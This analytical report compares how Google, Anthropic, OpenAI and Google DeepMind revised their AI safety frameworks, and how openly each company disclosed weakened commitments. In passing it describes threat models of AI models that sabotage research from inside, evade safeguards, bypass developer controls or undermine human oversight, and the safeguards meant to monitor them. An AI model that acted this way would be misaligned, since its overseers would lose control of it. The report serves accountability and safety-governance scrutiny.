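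Two senior executives, Manyika and Hassabis, announced the revision, so it would be odd to call it silent as a whole. However, the test applies to each commitment separately. They wrote that Google was updating its principles and set out the new ones, but they didn't mention the 2018 list of excluded applications or the pledge not to build weapons, which Google had dropped.

The stricter label, "silent", seems right to me for Google's deletion, though one could argue for "partly announced" because the passage on national security hints at the direction of the change. Google had always allowed itself to do national security work that did not involve weapons, so a reader could take the passage as a restatement of the old position. The post did explain the company's reasons better than OpenAI's changelog had in 2024.

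Google also left its original 2018 announcement online, with the four excluded areas still in it, and added a note at the top linking to the updated principles. This made the deletion easier to check, because readers could compare the two texts without an outside archive.

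## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 to 3.4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public history of any safety framework, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic lists every version on its website and describes each revision, so most disputes about the policy are about what a change meant and how prominently the company disclosed it.

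In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous their abilities were, and set safeguards for each level. Since version 2.0, the term has referred only to the safeguards. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use in making weapons of mass destruction.

| Version | In effect from | Redline | Main changes |
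|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | n/a | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | More flexible tests and safeguards; narrower pledge to pause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | Complete rewrite; end of the unilateral pause |
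| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | New definition of the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Research threshold revised again; new rules for Risk Reports |

Anthropic revised the policy eight times across its nine versions and published a redline for five of those revisions. Zhu lists the same eight revisions in a table, although the text of the study gives the total as seven. Version 3.4 still seems to have been the latest on 12 November 2026, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page more recent than a risk report from August.

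### The pledge to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. The closest passage in version 2.0 covers a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards when Anthropic can't implement them immediately. Shortened, the change looks like this:

```
- we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models ...
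+ we will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels ...
```

Under the new wording, Anthropic could respond to a shortfall with substitute safeguards. These could be faster or simpler to implement than the required ones, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would decide whether the substitutes did.

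Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision and classifies it as silent. A reader of the changelog would probably have concluded that the pledge was unchanged, because Anthropic wrote at the top that it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Part of the pledge survived as late as version 2.2, in which Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model turned out to be at least as capable as one that already required ASL-3 security, until it had put that security in place. This promise was much narrower than the original, and readers could not tell this from the changelog.

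Anthropic was more open about the rest of the revision. Of the 79 material changes Zhu counted, the company announced 35, partly announced 32 and did not announce 12. Several of the announced changes loosened the policy. Anthropic said it would test a model comprehensively after six months of improvements instead of three, and that it had dropped some numerical rules, such as spending 1 percent of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. It also said it no longer promised to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy.

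Anthropic also listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0. In one case, it finished a round of evaluations three days late. It said the delay had improved the evaluations and that the new six-month interval would prevent rushed work in future. That argument is reasonable, and Anthropic wasn't required to disclose the shortfalls.

### The promise to define level 4

In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It worked one level ahead so that it would write the rules for a dangerous model before building it.

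On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but could not rule out that it did. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day, pointed out that the policy still didn't define ASL-4 and argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

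An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4, the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests of whether a model was approaching the next level, and that the current policy didn't include them.

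The most relevant text is the changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still reproduces. In it, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" its promise to have the tests for each level ready by the time it built models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

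Anthropic (2026) summarised version 2.1 on its policy page as "minor updates". The summary includes the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but not the one it replaced.

Obsolete later updated its article to clarify that a redline linked from the version history page discussed the change, though the page itself did not highlight it. A later copy of the page has only one redline from that period, comparing versions 2.1 and 2.2, so the reporter had probably found the March changelog entry reprinted there.

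Anthropic announced this change in its changelog, which identifies both the commitment and its removal. The complaint about prominence is still partly fair, because anyone who relied on the web summary would have missed the removal. The removal came less than eight weeks before the release that would have tested the commitment.

Obsolete also asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose each change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. This procedure should prevent careless edits, but it gives the public no say. Under the current text, Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

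### The security edit of May 2025

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which it was about to apply to the model. The standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy.

The only employees the old text explicitly excluded from the threats Anthropic had to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

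Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote and gave its reasons in the changelog. ASL-3 was partly a response to the danger that a model could help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For that to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic argued, large numbers of people would need access to an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak (a general method of bypassing the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The other danger was a model that could automate AI research. There, Anthropic mainly worried that the model would sabotage its work from the inside, which wouldn't require anyone to steal it.

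Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected on X the day after the release. He accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

He read the new text as dropping protection against any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders didn't know how many employees had this access, but if a large share of the technical staff did, the change was not minor. It could also weaken protection against outside hackers, who often get in by taking over an employee's account.

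Greenblatt also rejected most of the company's reasoning. He argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and copies could then spread to people who wanted to make weapons. If a hostile or less careful developer obtained a model that could automate research, it might greatly speed up their work. He had some sympathy for the company's argument about weapons, but thought that security mattered a great deal for models that could do AI research.

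Greenblatt's argument about research seems the stronger of the two. Anthropic's reply covers sabotage by the model but doesn't address what a rival could do with a stolen copy.

"Quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic disclosed the edit on its policy page, in the changelog and in a redline. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had already revised the list of attackers covered by ASL-3 in October 2024, and its argument for excluding insiders would have been more convincing then than eight days before it had to meet the standard. Anthropic may have noticed the problem only when it tried to implement the safeguards, an ordinary reason for a late correction, or it may have realised it couldn't meet the old standard in time. The published texts are consistent with both explanations.

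### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

At the start of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it gave up that commitment in most circumstances.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, for instance, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even top-tier states couldn't cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing such models. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research and detailed logging of critical AI development work. But Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

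Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining whether the benefits justify them. The Roadmap contains Anthropic's goals for improving its safeguards. The company describes these goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

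- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

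Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation that worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the latest models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

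Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company wouldn't have helped anyone by stopping model training. He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, explained his own reasons on the forum LessWrong. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, partly because he felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might loosen key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people had easily come to believe Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

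Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It feared that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

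How much it matters that the old promise was removed depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have kept it. If Anthropic was never going to stop while its rivals continued, removing the promise did little harm and made the policy more honest. But if there was a reasonable chance Anthropic would have stopped, the promise was a real restraint, and it also gave governments and other companies some reason to believe a joint pause was possible.

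Every leading developer can make Kaplan's argument and say, perhaps correctly, that stopping alone would achieve nothing. As a result, nobody stops. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the policy and says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to build or release an unsafe model, because that promise has no exception for what competitors are doing. However, Anthropic met the Seoul duty to explain a change of approach by publishing its reasons at length.

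### What the announcement of version 3.0 left out

Anthropic was open about the pause, but not about all the other changes. Zhu counts 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and classes 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. Twenty-six of the changes added new commitments. Of the 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

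The policy's changelog describes version 3.0 only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement. Zhu puts the company's whole account at 14,274 words but finds only three separately listed items in it. Readers could learn a lot about why Anthropic had changed its approach without learning which promises it had dropped.

| Commitment in version 2.2 | In version 3.0 | State |
|---|---|---|
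| Pause training if a new model matches one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is in place | Delay only in the scenarios that depend on competitors | Announced |
| Delete a model's weights as a last resort for security | Removed | Announced |
| Reassess a model after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of improvements | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Partly announced |
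| Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards than ASL-2 | Removed | Silent |
| Plan audits of the security programme, including independent testing | Moved to a separate compliance framework, in more general terms | Silent |

Anthropic used the list of capabilities to track those that could pose serious risks but for which it did not yet have a clear threshold or set of safeguards. Risk Reports must now explain how Anthropic decides which threats to assess, so they may include some of the same information. However, the company no longer promises to maintain such a list, and it didn't mention dropping this commitment in its account of the revision.

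Part of the promise about security audits remains in Anthropic's compliance framework, which says that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not connect the missing audit commitments to that document.

"Effective compute" combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Under the old rule, a sudden jump in a model's power would trigger new tests. Anthropic announced the new reporting schedule but did not say that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

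Not all of the 28 announced changes were easy to spot. Zhu counts the removal of the commitment to delete weights as announced, but the passage cited for it doesn't mention weights. In that passage, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", which Zhu considers sufficient because it identifies a class of commitments and the direction of the change. Zhu had originally classed the removal as partly announced. Readers would still have had to compare the two versions to find out what Anthropic would now do with a model it couldn't secure.

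### What redlines add

A redline would have shown all of these edits, but the rewrite was so complete that the redline might have been little more than the old document crossed out, followed by the new one. Redlines are more useful for smaller revisions such as version 3.1, which Anthropic published five weeks later.

Zhu traced 61 commitments through that revision and found five material changes: four weakened existing commitments and one added a new commitment. The redline shows all five. Anthropic also described the revision in two other places, but both descriptions were incomplete.

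On the policy page, Anthropic reported "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance. The first clarified that the threshold for automated research referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, rather than in researchers' productivity. The second clarified that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy didn't require it.

The changelog inside the document has a third item, about how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, but doesn't give the direction of the change. According to the same changelog, the edits to the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". Neither account mentions an edit to the rule for when a Risk Report must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally.

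Without the redline, Anthropic would have announced three of the five material changes, partly announced a fourth and made the fifth silently. The redline fills those gaps, but it marks fifteen passages and leaves readers to separate the six editorial ones from the nine that matter. Anthropic doesn't state the direction of two of the five material changes anywhere, so readers have to work it out from the wording.

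Anthropic has published redlines for all its revisions since version 3.0, and readers still need them because the changelog can be too vague to show the effect of a change. In the changelog for version 3.3, Anthropic said it had revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this description whether a model would cross the new threshold earlier or later than the old one.

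The three revisions without a redline are versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. They include the two big rewrites and the revision in which Anthropic dropped its promise about level 4.

### Version 3.4 and the research threshold

The changelog for version 3.4 is more informative. It lists five changes, most with some explanation. One loosens an internal check. Anthropic was previously supposed to give fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Now it must give them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Another tightens the policy by requiring Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public report.

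The most important change is to the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", the term used in both remaining promises to delay. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must also have the report reviewed externally.

One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast, with automation plausibly a major cause. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company wanted the threshold to capture the start of a process in which AI improvements lead to further improvements, and it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

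According to Zinner, METR later calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect, but most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Since it reached this conclusion under the revised wording, it probably hadn't changed the definition just to avoid meeting the threshold. Still, whether a company meets a threshold can depend on how it defines it, and Anthropic revised this definition twice in four months.

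Since version 3.0, many of Anthropic's specific goals have been in the Roadmap, which it can change without issuing a new version of the policy. It keeps old goals in an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One was to develop a method of finding jailbreaks at least as effective as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Readers can check the original wording in the archive, but they would miss the change if they compared only versions of the policy.

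On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

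*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry needed to slow down. Amodei proposed laws to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic had once promised to do alone. The laws would also bind competitors, which is consistent with the reasons the company gave in February. Amodei described Anthropic's own steps as voluntary, so the company could reverse them without changing the text of its policy.

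## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its twelve-item changelog

OpenAI has published two versions of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and its replacement, version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. An appendix to version 2 contains a changelog of twelve numbered items, more than any other company account that Zhu traced, so it is a good test of how much readers can learn from a detailed changelog.

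Zhu counts 42 material changes between the two versions. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and made 10 silently. Zhu's figures also show how disclosure varied with the direction of the change:

| Change to a commitment | Total | Announced | Partly announced or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Strengthened | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Added | 10 | 6 | 4 |

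OpenAI clearly announced most of its new commitments but only about a third of the changes that weakened old ones. Overall, it announced 43 percent of the changes, about the same share as Anthropic in its first rewrite and three times Microsoft's share.

### From four risk levels to two thresholds

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. It planned to score each model as low, medium, high or critical for each risk, with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

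Version 2 has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases such a model. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

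OpenAI changed its test for safeguards from a score on a fixed scale to a broader judgement about whether they were sufficient. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards brought its score down to medium. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) makes the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously stopped at medium.

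### What the twelve items disclosed

OpenAI introduced the changelog with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. The items cover:

1. How capabilities, risks and safeguards relate to one another
2. Definitions of High and Critical, and the removal of "low" and "medium"
3. Five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track
4. A new list of tracked capabilities, without persuasion or nuclear and radiological weapons
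5. Research Categories, a second tier of capabilities that OpenAI will study but that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking
6. More detail on how OpenAI tries to draw out a model's full abilities in tests
7. Guidelines on safeguards for each risk
8. Two standard reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards
9. A new method of judging whether safeguards work
10. A lower priority for safety drills
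11. An approach to "marginal risk", including the case where another developer releases a dangerous system
12. The roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership

Some of these items plainly disclose a loosening. In the beta, the Safety Advisory Group was to call for drills at least once a year so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency. In item 10, OpenAI says it no longer prioritises these drills. In item 4, it says just as plainly that it will now handle persuasion through its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and misuse investigations.

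OpenAI's reason in item 2 is less convincing. It wrote that the low and medium levels "were not operationally involved" in its work, but medium had been the highest level at which it could release a model. OpenAI may have meant that a model triggered new requirements only when it reached high, and version 2 does keep a threshold at that level.

Item 9 gives a better reason for dropping the old scores. OpenAI had planned to rerun its tests of dangerous capabilities on the model with safeguards in place, but now called this approach flawed. A model that refused every test question would get a reassuring score even if an attacker could easily get around the refusals.

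The changelog's wording makes the revision sound more like an expansion than it was. Four items begin with "Clarify", and most of the others begin with verbs such as "Introduce" or "Provide". Only the item on safety drills begins with a verb that suggests OpenAI will do less.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The most controversial addition covers what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for the same kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and it must also:

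- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that an unsafe rival model would make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI could reduce that danger by restricting its own model. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, refusing them prevents less harm.

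Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the new framework by telling Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. The conditions partly answer this criticism, because OpenAI can't simply match a careless rival. But the least careful developer can still affect how much protection OpenAI requires, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when several companies measure risk relative to competitors, they could all weaken their standards over time.

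The clause's main effect is that OpenAI might lower its safeguards. Readers of the changelog alone could easily have missed this, because item 11 describes OpenAI's approach as one for "maintaining responsible safeguards". The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is much clearer. It says "we may adjust our requirements" and lists the conditions. Zhu classes the change as announced based on item 11, but the announcement is better evidence for that label.

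### Fine-tuned and compressed models

One of the silent changes is in a footnote about models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling it (training a new model on its outputs), or quantizing it (compressing it by storing its numbers less precisely). If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

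The footnote doesn't exempt models derived from one that has already reached High. The exemption is partly sensible, since compressing a weak model is unlikely to make it dangerous. Fine-tuning is more worrying because it can teach a model new skills, and OpenAI might not have reason to suspect an increase in capability if it hasn't tested for one.

OpenAI made a related change to how it tests the original model. In the beta, it promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" to find out how much help a determined attacker could get. In version 2, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release the model's weights. In item 6 of the changelog, OpenAI promises "more detail" on these methods but doesn't mention that it dropped the commitment to test fine-tuned versions.

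Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and criticised it on X: "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." He also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and that the update had probably taken a lot of work that "wasn't strictly required". Goldman and Kahn reported his comments without a reply from OpenAI.

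Adler's criticism seems largely right. Version 2 still provides for fine-tuning tests in some cases, but OpenAI dropped the general promise, and readers could not have learned that from its changelog.

### Outside access and other omissions

The other silent change that Zhu highlights concerns outsiders' access to OpenAI's models. Shortened, the two passages are:

```
- We will also continue to enable external research and government access ...
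+ If we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing ... then when available
+ and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties ...
```

The old promise applied to model releases in general. Under the new one, OpenAI works with outsiders only if it decides that a release needs deeper testing and outside involvement is possible. The new clause also doesn't mention governments. Zhu first recorded the old promise as removed, but reclassified it as weakened because this discretionary clause partly overlaps with it. Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions the change.

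Comparing the two versions turns up other changes that OpenAI left out of both accounts:

- In the beta, independent third parties were to audit OpenAI's risk evaluations, on a schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 has no general promise of such audits, although it does require outside audits of security.
- In the beta, OpenAI was to repeat its tests whenever a model's "effective compute" more than doubled. In version 2, it tests models before deployment and, if its forecasts justify it, at a checkpoint during development.
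- In the beta, leadership was to consult the board when appointing members of the Safety Advisory Group. In version 2, leadership appoints them without any stated duty to consult.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, advised readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025): "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete."

OpenAI's practice has since gone further than the weakened promise requires. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is good evidence that the 2025 edit did not end outside access, but the framework still leaves that access to OpenAI's discretion.

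### Was the new version better?

Several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. Goldman and Kahn report that these experts also liked the update's clearer risk categories and greater emphasis on new threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies on safety, called version 2 "clearly better" than the beta. He thought it explained more sensibly how tests and safeguards fit together. He also welcomed its attention to misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend), including when only OpenAI staff are using the model. But he still considered the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

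Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to rely on OpenAI's terms of service because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

Stein-Perlman's overall verdict is a useful check on Zhu's counts of thirty weakened commitments and two strengthened ones. Those counts give a lost safety drill the same weight as a new system of safeguards reports, so they show that OpenAI loosened many specific promises but not whether the framework as a whole became less protective.

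### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

One of the new rules on misalignment caused a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. In version 2, cybersecurity is the only tracked category in which a High rating explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment, and the requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment".

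According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. Adler and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

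OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The risk description beside the list of required safeguards says that models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the list itself does not include that condition.

An appendix to the framework further weakens OpenAI's case. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can establish to meet the standard. This suggests that OpenAI had to show the model lacked autonomy before relying on that as a defence, which it could hardly do without a reliable test. The critics' reading therefore seems better.

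OpenAI doesn't appear to have edited the disputed wording afterwards, so the 2026 dispute was only about how to interpret it. Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, has no file of the framework later than 11 June 2025. That day, OpenAI replaced the PDF under the same version number, but only to fix punctuation and remove a duplicated passage.

### New documents beside an unchanged framework

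Since then, OpenAI has set out more of its safety practices in other documents. On 28 May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. This document, which shares its name with Microsoft's safety framework, is OpenAI's official framework under the California law.

OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI therefore has both a voluntary framework and a separate compliance document, as Anthropic does.

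In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

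OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was the first to reach Critical. In version 2, OpenAI had written, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework", before any model reached that level. Yet the Astra post still linked to the April 2025 announcement, and Zhu's collection contains no newer version. OpenAI did not break a firm promise, since it wrote "expect to" rather than "will", but the update had apparently not appeared by the time it was due.

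Version 2 also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It has no rule about where OpenAI must publish them. The Astra post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI may have met the condition in that blog post rather than in the framework.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring written, evidence-based safety arguments for continuing major training runs. The company said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use, protecting them against misuse after release, and disclosing incidents.

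OpenAI presents the November post as an explanation of how it manages risk, and neither the title nor the section headings describe it as a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The post therefore does not seem to replace or formally amend the framework. Version 2 still appears to be current, even though OpenAI has now described many newer safety practices elsewhere.

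## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and its altered thresholds

Google DeepMind has revised its safety framework three times. Its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists versions 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026). Only version 3.1 came with an itemised changelog. For version 3.0, readers had to rely on a blog post, which gave little sign that several of the framework's thresholds had become vaguer.

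### Critical capability levels

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model at one of these levels may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. To set a level, Google works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need.

Google tests its most powerful models with "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold, set so that Google should notice a model's progress before it reaches a critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, an internal body must approve a safety case (an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough) before general release.

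Version 1.0 of the framework came out four days before the companies signed the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the framework's four risk areas as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 2.0 came out a week before the Paris summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), and on the same day Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

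Google DeepMind said in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it had drawn on wider research and on its experience applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. It said it had added a recommended security level for each threshold, a more consistent review of safeguards, and a first approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. The post didn't mention that Google had removed autonomy as a separate risk area. Google disclosed the removal in a footnote to the framework, explaining that the new section on misalignment covered most of the same risk.

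### The threshold for faster AI research

One of the critical levels concerns models that speed up AI research itself. Google worries that this could lead to other powerful models being built unsafely, and that society might not be able to adapt in time. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed the definition of this level, shortened here:

```
- Can or has been used to accelerate AI development ...
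-   substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates
+ Has been used to accelerate AI development ...
+   substantially accelerating from historical rates
```

Under the old wording, an outsider could choose a measure of AI progress, calculate its average rate from 2020 to 2024, and check whether the current rate was about twice as high. The test was imprecise, since Google didn't name a measure and "2x" was only an example, and the outsider would also have needed evidence that Google's models had contributed to the acceleration. But if the rate had tripled and Google still denied that its models had reached the level, critics could have pointed to the text.

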